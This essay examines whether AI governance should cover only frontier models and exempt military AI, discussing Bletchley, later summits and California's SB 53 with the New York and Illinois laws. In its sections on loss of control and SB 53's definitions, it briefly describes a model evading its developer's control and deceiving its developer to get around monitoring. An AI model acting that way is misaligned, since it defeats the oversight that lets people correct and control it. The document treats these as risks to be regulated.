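# Whether AI governance should cover only the most capable systems and leave out military AI

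## The choices of scope in AI governance

AI governance consists of the laws, standards, international agreements and company policies that guide how people build and use artificial intelligence. The scope of each is the set of systems and settings it applies to. One widely held view is that governments should apply the strictest scrutiny to the few most capable general-purpose models, because those models could cause catastrophic harm, and should leave military AI to separate rules or to none. People often defend or attack these two positions together, though an argument for one is rarely an argument for the other.

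### The systems in question

A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks, and companies can build it into many products. OpenAI's GPT-5, which processes text, images and audio, is an example. Narrow AI does one task or a few very similar ones, such as playing chess. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, distinguishes a general-purpose model from the system around it. It classes ChatGPT as a system because ChatGPT combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software.

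Anyone who writes "general-purpose" into a rule has to decide borderline cases, because the line between general and narrow AI is less firm than the definitions suggest. In 2023 the UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the first international AI safety summit, set aside the image generator DALL·E 3 and the protein-structure program AlphaFold as powerful but narrow. Bengio and colleagues later classified the same DALL·E 3 as general-purpose, along with the newer AlphaFold 3, because they say researchers can adapt such models to other tasks, such as designing small proteins. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda from an international meeting of scientists, draws another awkward line by including general-purpose models that output robotic actions but excluding self-driving cars.

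The UK government paper defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", so a model stops counting as frontier once newer ones surpass it. In May 2026, *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the US think tank Third Way, named seven frontier models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. By November, two models that were not on the list, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, led an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many capability tests into one scale. Lawmakers cannot easily put "today's most advanced" into a statute, so most of them use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Researchers at CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, say this measure is appealing because it tracks capability closely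 for a given type of model and because a high cut-off spares smaller developers.

The leading models can now do a good deal of ordinary office work on a computer. In September 2026 OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of its current model, as able to fill in online forms, analyse scientific data, build a website and check that the site works. It scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, taking roughly 40 minutes per task in OpenAI's simulations. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 65.7% and taken about 75 minutes. However, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

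The use of AI has spread at least as fast as its capabilities have grown. CTV News reported that OpenAI passed one billion active users and two million business customers in July 2026. By early December, ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users, according to *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026). Because a single company reaches this many people, a rule on a handful of frontier models applies to very few developers but affects a large share of the world's population through their products.

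Anyone can download and run the trained parameters, or "weights", of an open-weight model. Such a model can be at or near the frontier of capability. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) judges a current example, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot, capable of many of the coding and agent tasks that Anthropic's revenue depends on. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that the best open-weight model scores about as well on cybersecurity as the top closed models from six to seven months earlier. Open-weight models are hard to regulate because users can strip out the safeguards more easily than with a closed model, and the developer cannot recall the weights after release.

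Catastrophic risk means the risk of mass casualties or very large damage from one event, though each law sets its own figures. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, set the threshold at mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage, according to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025). The standard example is a model that gives a novice enough help to make a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not exclude that possibility.

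The phrase "from one event" does a lot of work in that definition. A hiring program that wrongly turns away applicants for ten years may injure more people than a single disaster would, and it still falls outside. So a rule that targets catastrophic risk already embodies a judgement about which harms deserve AI-specific law, before anyone has argued over which models to cover. (The neighbouring term "systemic risk" is a trap for readers who move between documents. Bengio and colleagues use it for the effects of wide deployment across society, such as job losses, while the EU AI Act uses it for large-scale harm from the most capable models.)

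A dual-use system serves both civilian and military purposes. For example, a hospital can use a model that finds software flaws to repair its network, and an army's cyber unit can use the same model to break into an enemy's. Sexton notes that Anthropic and OpenAI restricted access to their newest models in the spring of 2026 because the models were so effective at both attack and defence. A regulator cannot tell whether such a model is civilian or military by inspecting the software, because that depends on who uses it and for what.

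### Four separate choices

Anyone who drafts a rule on AI has to choose which systems and uses it covers, which countries it applies to, and whether it is binding.

Drafters can choose which systems to cover by a property of the model, such as its training compute, or by the company that develops it. Ball and Ramakrishnan favour the company, and suggest that the rules could cover developers that spend above a certain amount on AI research each year. Drafters can also choose whether to regulate the model itself or the product built around it. Sexton points out that agent software such as OpenAI Codex, which connects a model to a computer and lets it act there, is not itself a frontier model, so duties on models alone would miss any risks the agent software adds.

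A law can also target one narrow use of AI, whatever system is involved. The US Take It Down Act makes it a federal crime to distribute intimate images of people without their consent. It applies to the person who spreads the image and places no restriction on any AI tool used to make it, which might be a frontier model or a small program on a home computer.

AI software crosses borders, but most laws apply only within the jurisdiction that passed them, so a developer may face a legal duty in one place and none in another for the same model. According to Sexton, in May 2026 the European Union, California and New York regulated frontier development and the US federal government did not. By August, ARI (2026), a US advocacy group, counted three states with statutes on frontier safety frameworks, which are developers' published plans for testing dangerous capabilities and responding to them.

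The same duty can be voluntary or legally binding. Bengio and colleagues found that twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and that most risk management in the industry remained voluntary, although a few jurisdictions were starting to write parts of it into law. A company that promises to test whether its models could help with biological weapons does the same tests as a company that is legally required to, but outsiders have different remedies if the tests don't happen.

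Two hypothetical rules show that these choices are independent. Suppose a parliament requires every developer of a frontier model to test it for dangerous capabilities before delivering it to any customer in the country, including the army, and imposes a heavy fine on those that don't. This law is national and binding, and it covers only frontier models but both civilian and military uses. Now suppose companies from forty countries pledge to publish error rates for every AI product they sell for civilian use, from chess programs to frontier chatbots, with no penalty for breaking the pledge. This pledge is international and voluntary, and it covers a wide range of AI systems but no military uses. Each rule is coherent, and a government could adopt both at the same time.

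AI governance can fail for reasons other than which systems it covers. If companies break a voluntary promise about frontier models, that is evidence against relying on promises, but it is weak evidence about whether frontier models were the right target. If a foreign developer releases a dangerous model beyond the reach of a national law, the problem is the law's geographic reach, and extending the law to narrow systems would not help.

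The two choices interact. A drone might carry a small image classifier trained only to recognise vehicles. A frontier-only law would leave it out because the classifier is narrow, so deleting a military exclusion from that law would change nothing for the drone. The deletion would change a great deal for a general-purpose model that an army buys from a commercial developer. Much of the software in weapons may therefore be excluded both as narrow and as military, and critics who want it covered would have to get both exclusions removed.

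### Three meanings of "exclude military AI"

A military exclusion is a clause or mandate that leaves military, defence or national security AI outside a set of rules. People use the phrase for three different arrangements. The differences are clear when, for example, a company sells a frontier model to a defence ministry, which builds it into a decision-support system, software that recommends targets while an officer formally decides.

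The mildest arrangement exempts only the military use of AI from civilian product rules. For example, those rules might require the operator of any high-stakes system to register it in a public database and explain its decisions to the people affected. A defence ministry would not have to do either for its targeting software, but the company that supplied the model would still have to test it for dangerous capabilities, protect its weights from theft and report serious incidents. The usual argument for this arrangement is that other law, above all the law of armed conflict, suits the battlefield better than rules written for banks and hospitals.

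A customer exemption goes further and lifts the developer's safety duties whenever the buyer is a military. The company may then skip testing the version it delivers to the defence ministry, even though that version may be the same as the one it sells to everyone else, or nearly so. Some dangers do not depend on the customer. Bengio and colleagues warn that a thief who obtains a closed model's weights could remove its safeguards, and this is as true of a copy on a military server as of one in a commercial data centre. A defender of this exemption needs to show that the ministry will do the testing and guarding itself, or that speed or secrecy is worth the added risk, and the case for exempting targeting software from a public register does not establish either point.

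The last arrangement is to have no rules, so that neither civilian law nor any military regime constrains what the company supplies or what the ministry does with it. Few people defend this openly, and the law of armed conflict would still apply to the conduct of war, whatever tools soldiers use. In practice, "no rules" tends to mean no rules specific to AI. That still leaves a substantial gap if existing law governs attacks but does not cover how a developer should test a model months before anyone fires a weapon.

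A clause that reads "this regulation does not apply to military systems" is compatible with all three. Which one a country has depends on its other laws and on whether the clause applies to the use or to the developer. The reasoning behind frontier rules shows why this matters. Sexton writes that a military with superintelligent autonomous weapons could cause the catastrophes AI researchers fear if it lacked adequate safeguards. Such weapons would far exceed human ability and would select and attack targets without further human action. He adds that democracies without them risk falling behind less restrained rivals.

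### The frontier-only approach and its rivals

The frontier-only approach places AI-specific duties on frontier models or their developers and on no other AI. Its main rivals are these:

- Use-based regulation attaches duties to what people do with AI, such as screening job applicants, whatever model they use.
- Layered regulation keeps special duties for frontier models and adds rules for less capable systems, which is roughly Sexton's position.
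- Reliance on general law adds no AI-specific duties and trusts existing rules on matters such as fraud, negligence and discrimination.

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose entity-based regulation, which is an alternative to compute thresholds more than to the frontier focus. It would still target frontier developers but change how a law identifies them. Instead of excluding military AI, governments could apply the same duties to armies and their suppliers, or write separate binding rules for them.

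Supporters of the strict position are easy to overcount, because people can want rules for frontier AI without opposing rules for other AI. Anderljung and Korinek (2024), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, called early on for oversight, reporting and risk management of the most advanced systems. By August 2026, according to ARI, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had each published a blueprint for federal legislation on frontier AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan explicitly set narrow systems aside, but they accept that harmful uses may need new laws. Bengio and colleagues limited their 2026 edition to frontier risks, dropping the previous year's questions about bias, privacy and copyright. They said this was partly because other bodies, including a United Nations scientific panel, would cover the broader issues. This division of labour works only if someone does cover those issues.

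## The Bletchley Park summit of 2023 and the case for starting with frontier AI

The UK government used a similar division of labour in November 2023, when it hosted the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. It limited the summit to frontier AI and a few other dangerous systems, and left most of the harms that people already blamed on AI to other bodies.

### How the UK government drew the scope

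The UK government's short introductory paper, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), set the scope of the Bletchley summit slightly wider than frontier AI alone. The focus was on the most capable general-purpose models, but officials added a small number of narrow systems with dangerous capabilities because they could not tell how general the riskiest AI of the future would be.

The summit addressed two risks. One was misuse, such as using AI to prepare a biological attack or break into a critical computer system. The other was loss of control, in which an advanced system stops acting in line with human values and intentions. Misinformation, discrimination and the mass automation of jobs were not on the agenda, although officials acknowledged that frontier models could contribute to all of them. The government thought these problems should be handled by bodies such as the OECD and the Council of Europe,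 and through each country's domestic policy.

The scope therefore limited both systems and harms, and a case had to meet both limits. A frontier chatbot that discriminated against job applicants would have met the limit on systems but not the one on harms.

The paper never mentions military use and does not expressly exclude armies. Its aim on misuse is to combat misuse "by non-state actors", which covers terrorist groups and criminal gangs but not defence ministries. The wording on loss of control has no such limit, and an army could lose control of a model as easily as a company could. Armies fell outside the paper's scope mainly because of how officials framed the problem. Critics could have contested an express exclusion, and the government would have had to defend it.

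Twenty-eight countries and the European Union then adopted *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). It omits the phrase about non-state actors and refers simply to "intentional misuse" and to unintended problems of control. Read literally, "intentional misuse" includes misuse by a state. But the declaration does not mention armed forces, and no government promised anything about its own. This omission presumably made agreement easier among a group that included the United States, China, Israel and Ukraine.

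The governments called fairness, privacy and bias "critically important" in the Declaration but devoted their joint agenda to frontier risk. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of it and to develop their own policies. They also assigned frontier developers a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including testing, but attached no legal duty to it. The lack of a legal duty suited Britain, which hosted the summit. According to Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’*, Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, had said a week earlier that Britain would not rush to regulate a technology it did not yet fully understand.

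### Where the term came from

Some critics argued that the industry had supplied the government's vocabulary. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science and society at University College London, wrote that OpenAI had coined "frontier AI", and Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* repeated the claim. OpenAI did not coin the phrase. Nerlich (2023), in *Frontier AI: Tracing the origin of a concept*, searched news and research databases and found uses from 2018, several in Chinese sources. In March of that year, *China Daily* reported that China's science minister wanted researchers to tackle "frontier AI-related science issues". In these early uses the phrase meant advanced research, with no suggestion of danger.

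The regulatory sense of "frontier AI" dates from July 2023, when Anderljung, Korinek and 22 co-authors published a paper defining frontier models as highly capable foundation models (models trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks) that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Four of the 24 authors listed an affiliation with OpenAI, and others worked at Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Later that month OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. By September the UK government had renamed its Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce. People at the leading companies therefore helped give the phrase the meaning that the government adopted within about two months, although OpenAI didn't invent it.

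The definition of a frontier model matters because it shifts over time. Infosecurity Magazine reported that Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body on data and AI, called "frontier model" an undefinable "moving-target term" that spared existing models from regulation. His colleagues Davies and Birtwistle (2023) wrote in *Seizing the ‘AI moment’* that some industry figures had claimed no model then in use counted as frontier.

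How far the charge holds depends on the wording:

- The Frontier Model Forum's definition covered models that "exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced existing models. Read literally, it left out every product already on the market.
- The UK government's "match or exceed" brought in the best models then on sale, but only until newer ones overtook them, however dangerous they remained.
- Anderljung and Korinek's definition depends on danger, so a model does not leave it merely by growing old. But somebody has to judge how dangerous a model might be before knowing whether the rules apply to it. The authors conceded this difficulty, and some of them preferred a definition based on pushing past existing capabilities.

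So Strait was right about the industry's version and partly right about the government's. A drafter could meet most of his objection by writing rules that cover a model for as long as it remains dangerous.

Other critics object to the word "frontier". *The harms of terminology* (Helfrich, 2024) called for rejecting the term "frontier AI". Schneier on Security's *How the "Frontier" Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (2024) connects the metaphor with American land grabs and gold rushes, in which people used talk of open territory to excuse exploitation. This is a fair warning about rhetoric, since a "frontier" sounds like something people ought to cross. It has less bearing on the scope of a law, because a parliament could call the same models "high-capability models" and impose the same duties.

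### The argument in four premises

The case for focusing on frontier AI is easier to test in numbered steps. Most of the argument comes from Anderljung and Korinek's paper, and the fourth premise comes from the UK government's scope paper.

1. The risk of severe harm grows with a model's general capability, so the most capable models carry most of it.
2. Dangerous abilities can appear in these models unexpectedly and spread quickly after release, so rules that begin only when someone uses a model come too late.
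3. Few companies can afford to build such models, so a government can oversee them cheaply and leave small developers alone.
4. Existing laws and institutions can handle the more ordinary harms of AI.

Conclusion: AI-specific oversight should start with frontier models.

**Severe risk and general capability.** The first premise is plausible for the dangers on the Bletchley agenda. Anderljung and Korinek point out that models trained with more compute tend to have broader and deeper abilities, and helping a novice to make a pathogen draws on several abilities at once. In 2023 this was a forecast, and they wrote that the models then in use did not yet appear to pose severe risks. The new safeguards of 2025 against biological misuse and the restricted releases of 2026 suggest that the forecast has held up fairly well.

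In an awkward counterexample from the same paper, researchers set a narrow drug-discovery program to search for the most toxic molecules it could find, and it produced more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. The paper nevertheless leaves narrow models out of its definition. It argues that a person who builds a narrow model to find poisons intends or at least foresees the harm, so targeted laws can deal with that person, and that legislators should urgently fill any gaps in those laws. The developer of a general-purpose model, by contrast, may not know that it can do the same thing. This is a good reason to use different laws for the two cases, but it doesn't show that the narrow program is safe.

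Davies and Birtwistle reject the premise more broadly. They argue that risk depends heavily on where people use a system, and that systems far behind the frontier can cause unexpected harm in a new setting. That is clearly true of a program that scores loan applications, where the damage depends on how many applicants it assesses and whether they can appeal. It is much less true of help with a pathogen, which a weak model cannot give in any setting. The two sides have different harms in mind. The premise is useful for deciding where to look for catastrophic misuse, but much less useful for working out which systems do the most damage overall.

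A model's overall error rate falls smoothly as developers add compute and data, but researchers have seen particular skills, such as unscrambling words or doing modular arithmetic, improve suddenly. Sceptics attribute these jumps to how researchers measure the skills, because steady progress looks sudden when a test gives credit only for perfect answers. Anderljung and Korinek reply that perfect answers are often what matters, and that nobody knows in advance which partial-credit score would have predicted the jump.

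Whichever side of that dispute is right, the case for regulation requires only that developers sometimes fail to foresee what a model will be able to do, and there is more direct evidence for that. Users of released models found that telling a model to reason step by step improved its answers considerably. Customers can also add abilities that the developer never tested by training a model further on their own data or connecting it to search engines and other tools.

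The evidence on spread is more striking, though the authors warn that their examples may not be typical. In February 2023 Meta announced a language model called LLaMA and let researchers apply for its weights. Within a week, people had posted the weights on several websites. In March a Stanford team spent less than $600 training LLaMA on answers from an OpenAI model, in an attempt to recreate ChatGPT. A rule that applies before release can prevent this kind of spread, which a later rule can't undo.

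But the fast spread of capabilities is also a problem for a rule that covers only the current leaders. Suppose a frontier model can find serious flaws in the software of power stations, and a year later a free model can do it too. By then the frontier may have moved well ahead, so the rule wouldn't cover the free model. In cybersecurity, free models now lag the frontier by little more than half a year. A supporter of the rule can answer that duties on the leaders still give people time to repair the software before everyone has the tool, which is a real benefit if someone uses that time.

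Rules limited to frontier AI would cover a small number of developers. Anderljung and Korinek put the cost of the most advanced models of 2023 at tens of millions of dollars. As one option, they suggested exempting any model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP of compute, which would have cost roughly $100 million or more. A regulator could check a training run against that threshold before it began, and a university laboratory would know at once that it was exempt.

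The authors acknowledged the weak points. Training methods improve every year, so the same amount of compute produces a more capable model, and a fixed threshold would leave increasingly dangerous models unregulated. As a possible remedy, they proposed lowering the threshold by formula. They wrote that if millions of people could one day build such models, it might be better to focus more on regulating uses. They also warned that companies could move to places with laxer rules, and that licensing could concentrate power in the few firms with licences.

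Frontier AI is easier to oversee in that a regulator has few companies to visit. But much of the expertise is inside those same companies, so the regulator has few other places to learn from. The paper lists "regulatory capture", in which an industry bends its regulator to its own interests, among the dangers. A government that wants an independent judgement has to pay for its own experts and computers. Britain did spend money on this, and Sunak cited £100 million for the taskforce.

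The premise that existing law deals with the ordinary harms of AI is the weakest of the four. In its scope paper, the government said Britain was addressing bias and similar problems through a white paper on AI regulation. Lilian Edwards, a professor of technology law at Newcastle University, replied that the white paper "makes no regulatory changes", as Infosecurity Magazine reported. The international bodies the government named could mostly offer principles and voluntary codes.

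Some of the summit's guests took a middle position. In a joint statement that the AI Now Institute published as *AI Now Joins Civil Society Groups in Statement Calling for Regulation*, they asked first for real enforcement of laws that already applied to AI, and then for new rules where those laws fell short. They agreed with the government that existing law covers a good deal, but said governments were not applying it.

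The other three premises support special duties for frontier developers whether or not bias law works. Only the fourth gives any reason to leave other systems without AI-specific rules, and Anderljung and Korinek do not rely on it. They write that frontier regulation should be "only one part of a broader policy portfolio" and that governments should urgently address the risks of current systems. Their argument, the best-known one for regulating frontier AI, is therefore for layered regulation. Similarly, *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls "frontier AI" a useful term but says that governance should reach beyond frontier models.

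### The distraction objection

Shortly before the summit, the TUC (Britain's trade union federation) and two campaign groups coordinated an open letter to Sunak. More than 100 organisations and individuals signed it, including Amnesty International, Mozilla and the main American union federation. The signatories called the summit "a closed door event" too concerned with speculation about remote risks, which they contrasted with losing a job because of an algorithm or facing unfair profiling for a loan.

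The letter's signatories object that frontier risks are speculative, that attention to them crowds out present harms, and that the companies that build frontier systems are shaping the rules. These objections need different answers.

Gina Helfrich made the bluntest complaint about speculation in *Casting new light on the war between AI ‘doomers’ and ‘boomers’*, written soon after the summit. She called existential risk "largely a bugbear and a distraction" and said that AI with human-level general intelligence was nowhere close. She wanted regulators to concentrate on biased models, the water and carbon footprint of AI, and the psychological harm to workers who filter model output. But a government can worry about a model that finds software flaws without believing that AI could cause human extinction, and that kind of risk has become far less speculative since 2023. Her argument is much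 stronger against concerns about loss of control, which are more distant, than against concerns about misuse.

*Anticipatory AI Ethics* offers a more general reply. It defends thinking ahead about AI, provided that people stay modest about their predictions and consider only futures they can reasonably understand from today's technology. By that standard, it makes sense to plan for somewhat better hacking tools but not to write detailed policy for a machine that no one can yet describe.

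There is little evidence for the crowding-out complaint. Ministers and journalists have limited time, but the European Union was negotiating its much broader AI Act when the summit met, and adopted it the following year. Some experts evidently saw no conflict either. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, signed the civil society statement on present harms, and one of its staff, Jess Whittlestone, was a lead author of the frontier regulation paper. Davies and Birtwistle themselves wrote that the choice "need not be a zero-sum game", because testing before release and clear accountability help with many kinds of risk.

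Later critics have moved towards that position. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp say they take the long-term risks of powerful systems seriously as well as the current ones. They want the debate to move from salvation and doom to who is responsible.

The complaint about company influence is the hardest to dismiss. An agenda about future models suits a company whose present products are causing trouble, even if everyone who drafts it is sincere. But this is more an objection to the guest list and the lack of enforcement than to the choice of systems. The UK government could have kept the same two risks and invited more unions and fewer executives. It could also have backed the agenda with law, as Anderljung and Korinek wanted. The summit adopted their scope but not their proposals for enforcement, although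 they had doubted that self-regulation would be enough and had discussed licences for frontier developers.

### A narrow agenda for a first meeting

The government itself defended the scope on practical grounds. In the scope paper, officials wrote that a two-day event needed "a small and focused discussion" among about 100 participants, and that it should not duplicate work under way elsewhere. They arranged four official events beforehand, at the Alan Turing Institute, the British Academy, techUK and the Royal Society, so that others could contribute.

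Starting with frontier AI has considerable merit because a meeting of 28 countries can make progress on weapons-related misuse in two days, but could hardly do the same for hiring, copyright, policing and unemployment together. The summit also led to the expert review that became Bengio and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report*, and to a second meeting in Seoul in 2024, where companies made written safety pledges. Experience with larger meetings also supports keeping them small. Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) predicted little progress on governance from the 2026 summit in New Delhi, where Indian officials expected 250,000 visitors, and recommended smaller and regional gatherings.

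This defence justifies starting with frontier AI, but it doesn't establish what should come second or when. Someone who accepted it in 2023 could consistently object several years later if governments still had no answer on everyday harms or military AI.

### From Paris to New Delhi

The summits widened after Seoul, but mostly in a direction the 2023 critics had not asked for. The third, held in Paris in February 2025, was called the AI Action Summit, whereas the first had "Safety" in its title. According to Sunil Abraham's *India AI Impact Summit 2026*, more than 100 countries took part in the Paris summit and 61 backed a declaration on inclusive AI.

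The New Delhi summit of February 2026 went further. IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* describes its stated goal as "demonstrable impact", with an emphasis on inclusive growth. According to Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), the organising idea shifted away from AI safety and towards the spread and adoption of AI. DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit raises India's profile in global AI landscape* reports that delegates even renamed a proposed "AI Safety Commons".

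The New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments are two voluntary promises by frontier companies and Indian firms. "Frontier" here mainly describes the companies taking part, whereas at Bletchley it referred to a class of dangerous models. The first promise, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*, is to produce evidence on how people use AI and how it affects jobs, skills and productivity. The UK government had deliberately left that subject to others.

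Many people in poorer countries welcomed the change. Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda* (2026) presents the Indian programme as a direct challenge to the earlier meetings' narrow agendas, because the programme treated AI as a path to development as well as a source of risk. Countries with few data centres and little access to the best models have reason to care about more than how companies in California test those models.

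Yet the wider agenda brought no firmer rules. The New Delhi declaration was supported by 86 countries, including the United States and China, but contained no concrete commitments to regulate AI, and critics called it too generic to protect the public, according to Dawn's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’* (2026). A second Brookings article, *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit*, argues that societal impact was never central at any of the summits and now seems to have disappeared from them.

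This counts against the simpler versions of the distraction objection. If frontier risk had kept unfair dismissals and biased loan decisions off the agenda, those subjects should have gained attention as frontier risk lost it, but trade and investment gained it instead. The evidence is modest, because this is only one series of meetings and politics in the host countries and in Washington changed over the same period.

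Geneva will host the next summit on 21 and 22 June 2027. La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the Swiss minister Albert Rösti said Switzerland wanted to focus on giving all countries, including developing ones, a part in AI. Speaking for a coalition of about forty countries, he also named arbitrary surveillance and disinformation among the threats that governments should recognise. In 2023 the UK government had left disinformation to other forums, and the open letter had accused it of neglecting surveillance, among other harms.

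## California's SB 53 and the attempt to define a frontier model

The summits placed no binding duties on developers. California did so in September 2025, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The law firm Goodwin (2025) called it the first frontier AI safety law in the United States and described the vetoed SB 1047 as a stricter version of it. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Most of the leading American developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, have their headquarters in California, which puts them within the state's jurisdiction.

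Legislators needed a definition of "frontier" that a company's lawyers could check. They based it on a quantity of computation, and that choice causes most of the difficulties with the law's scope.

### Who the law covers

*California SB 53* (2025), in AGORA's archive of AI legislation, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 operations. Anderljung and Korinek had suggested this threshold in 2023, and President Biden's executive order on AI used it later that year.

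The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (training in which a model attempts tasks and gets rewards for good results). Including later training was sensible because leading developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning.

A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or started training a frontier model, so the law covers a company as soon as training begins. A firm that downloads someone else's frontier model and adjusts it slightly seems to fall outside the law, because the definition depends on how much compute the firm itself has used or intends to use.

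The heavier duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", whose gross revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Revenue counts whether or not it comes from AI, so a large supermarket chain that trained a frontier model would qualify. A start-up that had spent billions of its investors' money on a more capable model would not qualify until the year after its revenue passed $500 million.

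Legislators knew that the act left some models out. In its opening findings, they wrote that they wanted warnings about the most advanced systems without "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". They added that these companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in the future and that California might then need another law.

### Fifty people or a billion dollars

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The scale of the harm is not enough by itself. The model must also do one of the following:

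- give expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The words "no meaningful human oversight" narrow the definition considerably. If a criminal directs a model step by step through an attack on a payment network that causes $2 billion in damage, the criminal is supplying the oversight. The attack therefore appears to fall outside the definition unless the model also evades someone's control. Yet the law does cover a model that helps a human with biological weapons. Legislators may have wanted to leave human hackers to criminal law, but the result is odd because help with hacking is one of the best-documented dangers of current models.

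The definition also leaves out harm from information that people could find elsewhere in a similar form, and harm from a frontier model combined with other software if the model did not contribute materially. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

### Lawful activity of the federal government

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". A developer's safety framework therefore does not have to plan for the US military using its frontier model in a lawful operation that kills 60 people.

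The exclusion is narrower than a general exemption for military AI. It does not mention foreign armies or state police, and it does not cover unlawful federal acts, although a state emergency agency is poorly placed to judge whether an air strike complied with the law of armed conflict. The law separately requires developers to report any loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury, with no exception for federal use.

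Under another clause, which could matter more, SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. Normally, a developer that delivers a new frontier model to the Department of War must publish a report on it, as it would for any other customer, though it may redact details for national security. But if the contract forbids the developer to disclose that the model exists, the reporting requirement presumably would not apply.

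SB 53 is therefore mostly an example of the mildest kind of military exclusion, which exempts military use but keeps the developer's duties. The contract clause makes a customer exemption possible, and the two parties who would benefit from that exemption write the contract. These provisions are weak evidence of legislators' views on military AI, because the US Constitution gives states very little power over federal military operations.

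### Duties and penalties

Large frontier developers must write, publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what they do when a model crosses one, how they protect unreleased weights from theft, and how they manage the risks of using their models internally. They must review the framework every year and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification.

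The law leaves nearly all of the safety framework's content to the company. It sets no test that a model must pass and names no capability that would block a release. The company only has to describe its approach to outside assessment.

When a frontier developer releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified one, it must publish a transparency report with basic facts such as the intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk in the report and describe the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. They must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from internal use every three months, unless they specify another reasonable schedule.

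All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger to life. These incidents include loss of control, theft of weights that leads to injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Developers may not retaliate against safety staff who report serious dangers to the authorities.

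Only the attorney general can sue for civil penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. The penalties apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller one that doesn't publish its transparency report breaks the law without risking this fine. The maximum for a single violation is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold, and it is trivial for the biggest developers.

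The attorney general can also seek a penalty when a large developer fails to comply with its own framework. I think this is the most important provision in the law and the one most likely to backfire. It makes a voluntary promise enforceable, which also gives the company's lawyers a reason to promise less. A company can change a commitment it finds inconvenient, as long as it publishes the change and the reasons on time.

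### New York, Illinois and the first year

New York and Illinois have since copied most of this design. New York's legislature first passed a stricter bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, with fines of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition of amendments that brought it close to California's law, including the 10^26 compute threshold and the $500 million revenue test. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which the law firm Latham & Watkins describes as substantially modelled on the other two laws. Greenberg Traurig, another law firm, says SB 315 combines a compute threshold with a $500 million revenue test.

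| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats |
| Independent audits | No | No | Yearly, from 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |

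The Illinois act's main innovation is its audits. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, point out that Illinois is the first state to make developers hire an independent third party to check their compliance every year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that the act has detailed rules on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest. An auditor can find out whether a company followed its framework, which outsiders in California mostly can't. But the act's scope is much the same as that of California's law.

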